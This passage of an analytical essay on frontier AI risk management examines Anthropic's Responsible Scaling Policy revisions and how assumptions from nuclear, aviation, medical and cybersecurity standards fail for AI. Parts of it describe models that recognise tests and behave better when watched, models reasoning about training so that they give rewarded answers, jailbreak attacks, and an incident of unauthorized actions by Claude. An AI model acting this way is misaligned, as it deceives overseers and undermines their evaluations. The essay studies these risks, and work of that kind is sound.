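On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It has two sets of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry. These can differ greatly. If a model could plausibly sabotage the company's work in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that it won't. Whatever competitors do, Anthropic promises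 only to describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the level of risk, though it expects to meet the higher standard as well.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. If careful companies stop while others continue, it argues, the least careful will set the pace of development and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also found that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for its highest levels, and that the American government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety.

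Another reason undermines the case for thresholds itself. Anthropic had expected to know when a model crossed one, but ended up in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests doesn't show that a model could help someone succeed in a laboratory. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they end. The threshold for automating AI research was also hard to judge. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult".

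Measuring an ability is therefore harder than the example with 100 students suggests. The trial would show that the model helps students with one task, but somebody would still have to judge whether that task was close enough to making a weapon.

In place of the old promise, the company now has to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskier ones it uses only internally. Each report must describe the dangers, test results, safeguards and residual risk, then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, makes eight main claims about misaligned models, such as that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It supports one claim, that severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed, with four weaker arguments based on earlier models, experiments, the training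 process and tests. Together these can make a strong argument, but only if a model that escaped one kind of check wouldn't also tend to escape the others.

A report must undergo outside review if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and its public version omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete version and have 30 days to comment publicly. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors, can also require a public or private review of any report.

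Anthropic must also publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as ambitious but not binding. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company met one of these goals in October, nearly three months early. It had built an automated system to find ways past its safeguards and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to do the same. This suggests that public goals can lead to safety work without the threat of a pause, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged whether it had met it.

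Four revisions followed version 3.0, and 3.4 was still current on 2 December, according to Anthropic (2026).

| Version | Date in 2026 | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research; states that the company may pause even if the policy does not require it |
| 3.2 | 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
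| 3.3 | 26 May | Redefines the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July | Revises the threshold for automated AI research again; requires the company to disclose each redaction; cuts the staff guaranteed a fully unredacted report from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people |

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI but gave their own views, at first reacted badly to version 3.0. They thought that dropping the pause commitment made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. In their view, a company that broke its own rule by deploying a model would have faced scrutiny from the public and perhaps regulators, but it would attract less attention by admitting in a risk report that the danger was unacceptable and justifying deployment anyway. They also noted that Anthropic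 had moved strong protection against theft by governments from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

Williams and Freund became more positive after studying the policy. Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place, and the reports would cover internal models, which can be dangerous before the public sees them. They also doubted that the company would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause, which at first applied only in an extreme emergency. Version 2 widened it to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it wouldn't keep.

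They also point out that the weaker consequences under the new policy make it easier for a company to be honest about the test. Under the old policy, a company that admitted its model had crossed a high threshold might have had to stop work, so it had a strong reason to find that the model hadn't.

Critics consider the change a broken promise. Williams and Freund partly agree, since Anthropic gave the impression that the commitment was binding and didn't correct people who believed it. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* quotes Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who blames AI companies for the race they now use as an excuse. He argues that they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

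Earlier revisions give the critics more support. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, and in the next version it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In May 2025, the same month it activated its level 3 safeguards, it stopped requiring its level 3 security to protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic found that rushing made the tests worse, and it argued that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk of widespread misuse. These reasons may be sensible, but a company can find a sensible reason to relax almost any rule when it becomes inconvenient.

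The charge is a fair criticism of how Anthropic presented its policy, but it is weaker as a claim that the company broke its rules, because Anthropic changed them openly and the old text allowed exceptions. That distinction hardly matters to anyone who relied on the commitment. A promise to pause is valuable only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and a voluntary policy can't guarantee that.

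Version 3.4 still requires Anthropic to delay if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and its own safeguards are worse than theirs. It has also slowed down by choice. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that teams reassigned after the incidents had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. On 30 November the chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in the next model's pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei said no incident had caused this delay and the company had used the time to fix more than 18,000 security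 issues.

### A threshold that depends on a forecast

Most capability thresholds concern what a model can do now, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can also depend on what the company expects. The threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if the company observes or expects improvement in AI abilities at twice the normal rate, provided automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

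Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If developers triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods in a normal year, the combined gain is 9 times. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a year at double speed would need a gain of 81 times, not 18. Anthropic compares the rate both with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Under version 3.4, the threshold isn't met if AI only keeps progress steady while other sources of progress diminish.

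A forecast is useful because the evidence arrives late. If research doubles in speed in January but the resulting models take six months to train and test, the company will have made a year's worth of ordinary progress before its tests reveal the change. The solvent store's manager would face the same problem with a large new order of drums, and would be wise to install a second sprinkler when placing the order, before the drums arrive.

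Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold in July. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version's figures. If that estimate could be wrong by 10%, the true factor could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 2.2, so measurement alone could not settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

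On 10 November, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company said its reasons were the abilities it expected future models to have and how fast its work was advancing overall, not anything its current models had shown. A day earlier, it had reported in a document on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model did not meet the threshold, though this assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is going.

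Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of the forecasts, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A company could misuse such a threshold by forecasting whatever suited it, such as slow progress if crossing the threshold would be expensive.

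Anthropic forecast fast progress, which supports the argument that milder consequences make companies more candid. But the declaration also obliges the company to do less than the old policy would have. Anthropic's own plan calls for ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended, and outside review of its reports. The policy also leaves unclear how some duties apply. It ties automatic outside review and the duties to delay to a "highly capable" model that crosses the threshold, but the rate of progress is a property of the whole company. In November Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

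In a later step that addresses the danger more directly, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of its successors. If a new model appeared every 60 days, the wait would cover about a quarter of each model's time as the newest. Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days, which at that pace would cover all of it.

### The language of safety engineering

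In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism". By this they mean replacing the established methods and terms of safety engineering with vaguer ones that permit more risk. They trace today's risk limits to early analyses of nuclear systems and argue that society should decide democratically how much harm to accept from AI. In their view, companies have taken over that decision and have used speculative dangers and a supposed arms race to justify looser limits. They worry most about military uses, where they want AI to meet the same limits as other defence and safety-critical systems.

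The borrowed term "safety level" can mislead readers who know IEC 61508, in which each safety integrity level sets a maximum rate of dangerous failures. An AI Safety Level sets no failure rate, so these readers could easily think that a model with "level 3" protection had passed a much harder test than it had.

Defenders of capability thresholds can argue that promising to meet the older safety limits would be meaningless for a frontier model, because nobody can show that it meets them. They can add that a reactor's safety limits were never meant to decide whether a chatbot should answer questions about viruses. These arguments work for new dangers such as misuse by the public, where there was no earlier limit to loosen, but not for AI that selects military targets or runs part of a power station. Those uses already have limits, and safety engineers usually conclude that nobody should use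 a model there if its developer can't show that it meets them.

### Judging risk relative to competitors

Companies loosen their limits most easily when they judge their own risk against what competitors are doing. OpenAI, like Anthropic, takes competitors into account. Its framework allows it to reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, though it must first confirm that the danger has changed and then publicly acknowledge the reduction. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

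Suppose five companies each create an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year. The combined chance is about 4.9%, and if one company stopped, it would fall only to about 3.9%. Each company can truthfully say that most of the danger would remain without it, but if all five continue for that reason, the chance stays at 4.9%.

But stopping could also make things worse. If a company stopped and its customers moved to a careless rival, raising that rival's risk from 1% to 2.5%, the total risk would rise to 5.4%. This is the best version of Anthropic's argument, and a good one if the estimate about the rival is right. But the company making the estimate can't see how its rival works internally, and it earns more money if it concludes that it should continue.

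Anthropic has partly guarded against this temptation. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. If the company also finds that risk across the industry is high, the report must describe what the company knows about competitors' safeguards and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make the company's reasoning visible, but they don't limit how much risk the company can justify this way.

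Williams and Freund conclude that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators inside companies, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself and on the pace of frontier development generally. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

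Amodei still rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October filing as a sign that it would slow down only if the whole industry did. The November delay shows that Anthropic will do somewhat more than that on its own. A law could spare companies from guessing what domestic rivals will do, but it would not bind developers abroad. In June, according to Quartz, Anthropic argued that a credible slowdown would need leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on each other, and warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos".

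## Which assumptions of older standards fail for advanced AI

A common objection to borrowing from older industries is that AI is too different from aircraft, reactors and milk. This is easier to judge by comparing each assumption behind the older standards with what people know about AI. The standards assume that a product has a known use, that the hazard won't adapt to the safeguards, and that the product will behave in use as it did in tests. They also assume that small accidents will happen before large ones and that the product will change little after approval. If one of these assumptions fails for AI, borrowing may still work, because another industry may already manage without it.

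*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a 2026 review by nearly 30 researchers, goes through the risk management process step by step and lists 39 unresolved problems. It sorts all but one of them into three kinds.

| Kind of problem | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing science | 8 | How to remove dangerous knowledge from a model so that it stays removed |
| Conflict with established practice | 18 | How to identify events that have never happened before |
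| Poor implementation | 12 | How to get developers to take foreseeable misuse into account |

Almost a third of the problems come from poor implementation, where people broadly agree on what to do but don't do it well. If AI were simply too different for older standards, we would expect few such problems. The 18 conflicts also support that objection less than they seem to, because they include cases where AI companies have departed from an established method that might fit, for example by setting thresholds for capability instead of harm, as well as cases where the method doesn't fit AI. The counts are only a rough guide, since the review presents its list as illustrative.

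### A known use

ISO 14971 and the draft European standard on AI risk management both start from what a product is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. ISO 31000 and COSO depend on this much less because they assess an organisation rather than a product.

A syringe manufacturer can list its product's main uses on one page. A frontier model may write a poem, check a contract and operate a web browser within the same hour. What it can do depends on how people word their requests and which tools they connect. If customers can choose from 20 tools, there are 190 pairs, and a pair can be dangerous even when neither tool is dangerous alone, as with the agent that used a calendar and an email account to reveal a medical appointment. Customers also retrain models for new purposes, which blurs the line between a product's user and its producer, as *Open Problems* points out.

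Chemical companies already sell products with many uses. Under EU law, a company that makes or imports a hazardous solvent in large amounts generally has to describe the conditions in which customers can use it safely. A customer that wants to use it differently can ask the supplier to assess the new use, and otherwise must usually assess it itself. An AI developer could similarly publish the conditions it has tested, and a customer such as a hospital that wanted to go beyond them would have to run its own tests or ask the developer to run more.

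The arrangement works better for solvents than for AI models. A solvent catches fire at the same temperature in every factory, while a model may be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. The arrangement also depends on honest customers, and a criminal won't tell the supplier what they plan to do, so the developer has to think of criminal uses itself. *Open Problems* finds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, and it classes this as poor implementation. Developers could therefore do much better without knowing every use in advance.

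### Hazards that respond to safeguards

As the FAA's exclusion of sabotage shows, aircraft safety calculations assume that hazards don't adapt. That assumption is reasonable for bird strikes, but people who want to misuse an AI model look for its weak points. In one public competition, participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven companies, according to *Open Problems*.

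Information security standards were written to deal with opponents like these. ISO/IEC 27005, the companion to ISO/IEC 27001, applies ISO 31000's steps to information security but leaves the choice of method to the organisation. NIST's 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* gives a detailed method.

The assessor first lists possible attackers, from lone outsiders and disloyal employees to foreign governments, and rates each one from very low to very high on three characteristics:

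- **Capability** is the attacker's expertise and resources.
- **Intent** is what the attacker wants to achieve, and how much it cares about being discovered.
- **Targeting** is how deliberately the attacker has chosen this organisation. Someone who sends the same fraudulent email to thousands of companies rates low, and a spy agency that studies particular employees rates very high.

The assessor uses these ratings to judge how likely an attack is within a set period. For accidents and equipment failures, the assessor can use past records instead. The assessor then judges how likely an attack is to cause harm if it happens, and finally combines the two judgements.

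NIST lets organisations choose how to combine the likelihood that an attack will be attempted with the likelihood that it would succeed. Suppose an AI company thinks there is an 80% chance that a foreign government will try to steal its model this year, and a 10% chance that an attempt would succeed. Multiplying the two gives 8%. NIST's suggestions include taking the higher figure, which gives 80%, and assuming that the attack will happen, which gives 10%. Two companies with identical beliefs could therefore report risks that differ by a factor of ten. NIST tells organisations to state which rule they used, and an AI developer that borrows the method should do the same. Assuming that the attack will happen is often sensible, because testing a defence is easier than finding out what a foreign government intends.

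NIST also warns of "threat shifting", in which attackers respond to a safeguard. They can wait, add resources, change their method or choose a less protected target. A company may be content if burglars go next door instead, but the public is no safer. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model, a new filter stops 90 of them, and 60 of those succeed with a competitor's unprotected model. The developer sees misuse of its model fall by 90%, but total misuse falls by only 30%.

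In *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Malcolm Murray, who led the work on modelling AI cyberattacks, names four traits of AI risk that no other single field combines. He matches each trait to a field that already deals with it and argues that AI developers should learn from those fields.

| Trait of AI risk | Field to learn from | What to borrow |
|---|---|---|
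| It changes fast | Finance | A named owner for each type of risk, and regular meetings of the owners |
| It often involves an adversary | Cybersecurity | Separate assessments of the attacker's strength and the defender's |
| It is broad | Enterprise risk management | Both internal and external auditors |
| It falls on society | Environmental risk assessment | Assessments that combine several types of harm and evidence |

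Murray thinks slower-moving industries such as nuclear power are probably the wrong place to learn how to handle rapid change. That is fair, but these industries have other useful methods. Murray's own group, for example, uses event trees and fault trees, which it took from nuclear power.

Cybersecurity shows that organisations can assess a hazard that adapts to their defences, though it hasn't made attacks rare. NIST expects highly capable attackers to defeat commonly available protections, and suggests redesigning work so that it can continue after a break-in. A bank can restore its records from a backup and repay its customers, but the release of a pathogen can't be undone. AI developers can therefore more safely borrow cybersecurity's methods for assessing attackers than its tolerance for successful attacks.

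*Open Problems* reports early evidence that developers can filter training data so that a model durably lacks knowledge of some complex scientific subjects, which leaves attackers less to exploit. Removing the knowledge after training works less well, because attackers can often restore it.

An AI agent could itself be the adversary. NIST's list of attackers includes the "privileged insider", such as an administrator with wide access to a company's systems, and a developer could assess an agent as one, using its permissions and test results. The comparison is imperfect because copies of one model may all have the same flaw, whereas employees differ from one another and may notice a disloyal colleague.

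### Behaviour in tests and in use

Nearly every product standard relies on tests to predict how the product will behave later. A dairy has to make its heating tests realistic, but it can assume that being tested doesn't change how bacteria respond to heat. This assumption can fail for advanced AI, because a system may recognise a test and behave differently.

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect the conditions of an official emissions test and reduce their emissions while it lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers found the discrepancy by driving cars fitted with measuring equipment, and since 2017 new types of car in the EU have had to pass an emissions test on the road as well as one in a laboratory.

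In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that frontier models can often tell when they are being tested, and that some behave better when they notice. They also found models that sometimes reason, unprompted, about how their conduct in training will shape their later behaviour. Such a model could give the answer it expects its trainers to reward so that training doesn't change its other tendencies. These findings make good behaviour in training and tests weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though they don't show that models routinely hide bad intentions.

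The more tests a model recognises, the weaker the evidence they provide. By the 3/N rule, 10,000 independent tests without misconduct would normally show that the rate of misconduct is below 0.03%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, only 1,000 tests are informative and the upper limit rises to 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

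Volkswagen's engineers wrote the code that detected emissions tests, so an investigator could in principle find it, but nobody writes the equivalent part of a neural network. AI developers can monitor models in real use, much as road tests measured the cars' emissions in normal driving, but this works best for behaviour that is common and not too harmful. Developers can't responsibly give a model a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe to test how it behaves.

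Tests can also mislead when the model behaves the same way in testing as in use. *Open Problems* notes that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing power or poorer tools than later users will have. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2% of attempts, a tester who tries once will probably see it fail, but a user who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one success.

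Short tests can miss harm that builds up slowly. The review cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate conversations in which ChatGPT gave harmful advice. A test confined to single conversations could not have shown that pattern.

Other industries use safety margins to allow for ordinary testing errors, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to do the same. The margin has to cover tests that underestimate a model, improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that people get around. According to *Open Problems*, company frameworks often have no such margin. A margin helps when a test result is somewhat too low, but nobody knows how large it should be for a model that deliberately behaves differently during tests.

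### Small accidents as warnings

Aviation regulators and medical device makers both check their earlier judgements against how products perform in use. This works only if minor failures appear early enough for someone to fix their cause before it leads to something worse.

A warning helps only if it reaches the people who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. They realised what was wrong in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to send new instructions to other plants, but the instructions had still not gone out 18 months later, when much the same thing happened at Three Mile Island and about half the core melted.

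Small AI incidents are common, but the system for learning from them is poor. *Open Problems* finds that the main databases rely on voluntary reports and public attention, so they over-represent striking cases. There is no shared definition of an incident, most legal duties to report are in the EU, and only a small fraction of reported incidents lead to any visible response. The review classes these as implementation problems. Aviation offers a model for part of the solution. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots and others can report near misses without their names being passed to the FAA, which could punish them.

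Better incident reporting would not help if the largest accidents were not preceded by smaller ones of the same kind. A thousand reports of chatbots giving bad medical advice reveal little about whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen. Every model before the first one that can do this might also be too far from that ability to cause a minor incident. The review therefore treats unprecedented events as conflicting with established practice.

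Nuclear regulators have partly dealt with this by estimating how likely each minor fault was to lead to a severe accident. In the earlier example of a reactor with two emergency cooling channels, 1% of the failures in one channel had a cause that also disabled the other. If that reactor loses its normal water supply and one channel fails to start, there is about a 1 in 100 chance of core damage. Regulators can learn a lot from such an event even when the second channel works and the core is unharmed.

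An AI company could do something similar with its own safeguards. Suppose the model agrees to 40 seriously dangerous requests in a year, but a separate filter stops all 40 answers. If the filter misses 5% of such answers, about two others probably reached a user, which is a warning even if nobody has reported harm. The calculation fails if attackers have found a kind of request whose answers the filter always misses. The method also works only for accident sequences that someone has already thought of.

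### Products that change

*Predetermined Change Control Plans*, an article on medical AI, points out that conventional approval assumes a device will not change after the regulator approves it. Frontier AI changes far too fast for that assumption to hold. The current edition of ISO 31000 dates from February 2018, a few months before OpenAI described its first GPT model. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and a developer that releases a model every four months would release 15 in that time.

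The slow reviews matter less for a general process than for detailed technical rules. A company should still set criteria before it assesses a risk, even if that advice is old. The larger problem is that a finding about one model may not apply to the next, or to the same model after an update. In information security, NIST addresses this problem by treating every risk assessment as valid only for a limited time and asking organisations to decide in advance how often, and after what changes, they will update it.

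Medical regulators have gone further by approving some changes before they happen. A US law of December 2022 lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) applies the idea to devices that use AI. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make.
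2. A protocol for developing and testing each change, including the results it must achieve.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks.

After approval, the manufacturer can make a change without returning to the FDA if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer has followed the protocol. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, which usually require a new application. When presenting the FDA's *Draft Guidance* (2024) on such plans for all types of device, officials stressed that a plan should contain only a few specific changes and that the device must keep its intended use.

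The law also prevents a gradual decline in standards. American manufacturers often get clearance for a new device by showing that it is equivalent to an older one. If the older device had a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before the changes. AI developers that compare each new model only with the last one lack this protection.

The developers of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, updated it under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to meet the original targets for both detecting the disease and correctly ruling it out. The developers made sure that no patient's data was in both the training set and the test set, and checked that the update was no worse than the old version for particular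 groups of patients.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defined in advance, though *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A proposed reform would also bring such plans into the EU's rules on medical devices. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can foresee, and makers of innovative AI often can't foresee them.

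This limit is much tighter for frontier AI. A developer could write a plan for retraining a filter, with a minimum share of dangerous requests that the new filter must catch, but it could not write one for a new model whose abilities it will discover only by training and testing it. That model would need a fresh assessment, though plans for routine changes would at least leave reviewers more time for it.

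Finance also moves faster than its regulators can write rules, and Murray's proposal to give each type of risk an owner would help a developer react between assessments. But banks and exchanges have another advantage, which is that they can often suspend activity. American stock exchanges generally halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls 7% in a day. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers almost as quickly, but it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

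### How far each assumption fails

| Assumption | How far it fails for frontier AI | What finding would change this |
|---|---|---|
| The use is known | In part: it fails for a general-purpose model but can hold for a specialised product built on one | Usage records showing that a short list of uses accounts for nearly all serious harm |
| The hazard doesn't adapt | Outright where people misuse AI | Safeguards that withstand years of attempts by skilled attackers |
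| Tests predict use | In part for abilities; outright for good conduct if the model can recognise the test | Tests that correctly predict the rate of misconduct after release, for several generations of models |
| Small accidents come first | In part: it holds for common harms, but nobody knows whether it holds for catastrophes | Investigations showing that severe incidents usually followed milder ones with the same cause |
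| The product stands still | Outright | Reliable predictions, before training, of a new model's dangerous abilities |

The objection that AI is too different is right about several assumptions, but developers can still borrow from other fields. Information security manages hazards that are not passive, and medical regulators can approve some changes in advance. Murray's argument is strong on this point but is a weaker reason for confidence, because each field handles its own trait under easier conditions. Losses in finance can be fast but are mostly of money, and an organisation can usually survive the damage from a cyberattack. AI could combine fast change, a determined attacker and irreversible harm to people outside the company.

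Older standards offer the least adequate precedent for models that recognise when they are being tested. Road tests exposed Volkswagen's emissions-cheating software because investigators could safely observe the cars in ordinary use. That method won't work for behaviour that would be catastrophic the first time it occurred. Until developers can show that a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, they need safeguards that would work even if its behaviour changed, such as strict limits on what an agent can access.

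## Whether the likelihood of harm from AI can be estimated

A numerical limit on risk is useful only if someone can estimate how likely the harm is, and ALARP sometimes requires such an estimate too. Nobody can check forecasts of AI catastrophes yet, but nuclear engineers, NASA and banks all estimated the likelihood of rare losses before some of those losses happened, so their estimates can be compared with what happened.

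### Reactor accidents

The American government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 predicted that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, compare this with the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. The world's reactors had by then run for about 15,000 reactor-years in total:

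3 accidents / 15,000 reactor-years = 1/5,000 per reactor-year

This is four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for every reactor in the world, the chance of three or more such accidents would have been about 4%. The prediction was therefore probably too low, but three accidents are a small sample.

The rate also depends on what counts as an accident and which reactors are included. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) counts every commercial reactor in which a significant amount of fuel melted. This adds smaller accidents, such as one in 1969 at Saint-Laurent in France that melted 50 kg of fuel, and counts Fukushima's three damaged reactors separately. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a report for the NRC, collects other versions of the rate.

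| Accidents counted | Number | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | About 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | Benjamin and colleagues |
| Commercial reactors with significant melting | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,906 | Raju |
| The same, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,541 | Raju |
| Boiling-water reactors with containments of two early types | 3 | 1,900 | About 1 in 630 | Siu and colleagues |
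| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,840 | Siu and colleagues |

Siu and colleagues think such rates are a poor guide for regulators. Pooling reactors assumes they are interchangeable, but the risk at a plant depends heavily on its design, site and operation. Operators have also made many improvements since the early accidents. Recent estimates for 61 American reactors range from 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 a year, with an average of about 1 in 20,000. If that average had applied all along, American reactors would still have had about a 17% chance of at least one core damage accident by then, so Three Mile Island alone does not refute that estimate.

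Raju accounted for the improvement by letting the accident rate in his calculation fall steadily as the industry gained experience, by a factor of up to 50. He also allowed for some regions being safer than others. He then tested the accident rates that makers claimed for new designs, such as 1 in 1.4 million a year for Areva's EPR and 1 in 2 million for Westinghouse's AP1000. He found that the chance of the true rate being that low was far less than one in a billion.

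That result depends largely on the cap of 50. Even if safety had improved by the full 50 times, eight accidents would imply a current rate of roughly 1 in 24,000, so the model almost ruled out a design as safe as the makers claimed. Rose and Sweeting (2016) give more direct evidence on improvement. They estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents, depending on which list of accidents they used. But their rate implies only about 1.2 core melts a decade among the world's 440 or so reactors, with a 30% chance of none, so a decade without one would be weak evidence against their estimate.

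Pooling data from many plants is a reasonable way to test whether the industry's risk estimates tend to be too low, but a poor way to estimate the risk at a particular plant. The estimates have a fairly bad record on this test, apparently because they omitted some causes of accidents. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the 1975 study did not include the poor control-room instruments that turned a fault at Three Mile Island into a core melt, and that risk studies left out the kind of mistakes operators made at Chernobyl. They treat only Fukushima as a known type of risk. One accident of a known type in 15,000 reactor-years is close to what the 1975 study predicted, although a single accident is compatible with a very wide range of rates.

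Even a known risk can be hard to calculate. Fukushima had 13 backup diesel generators. Raju calculates that if each had a 1 in 10 chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, 12 would fail together about once in 100 billion years. The tsunami disabled 12 at once in a common-cause failure.

Analysts can also check estimates before an accident happens, by comparing risk studies of two plants built to the same design. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (Lochbaum, 2000), a critical report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, compared Callaway in Missouri with Wolf Creek in Kansas, which share the same blueprints. Callaway's owner estimated that a flood in one electrical equipment room was 10 times as likely to lead to core damage as Wolf Creek's owner estimated for the identical room. For a break in a small pipe, the estimates differed by a factor of 20. If the true risks were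 equal, at least one of the pipe estimates must have been wrong by a factor of more than four.

Lochbaum attributes the gap to different methods and assumptions, though some of it could reflect real differences in how the two plants operated. Another pair, Sequoyah and Watts Bar in Tennessee, had the same design and even the same owner. The original estimates made an accident at Watts Bar 13 times as likely as one at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, the ratio fell to two.

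Lochbaum also objects that the studies assumed plants had no design errors, although operators had reported 3,540 between 1985 and 1994. An NRC official told the commission's chairman that a design failure was not something "you can deal with in a probabilistic manner". Design errors are systematic failures, and aviation regulators decline to assign a probability to such failures in software.

### The Space Shuttle

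After the shuttle *Challenger* broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his account of the answers, reports that engineers estimated about 1 in 100 flights and managers about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

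NASA already had evidence against the lower figure. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. However, each shuttle used two such rockets. NASA officials objected that the record came from uncrewed rockets, and argued that the chance of success with a crew was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

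NASA flew the shuttle 135 times and lost two, *Challenger* and *Columbia*, or about 1 in 68 flights. The chance of losing two or more was about 39% at the engineers' estimated rate of 1 in 100, and about one in a million at the managers' rate of 1 in 100,000. The engineers' estimate was therefore reasonable and the managers' was far too low, although both groups worked for the same agency and had access to the same records.

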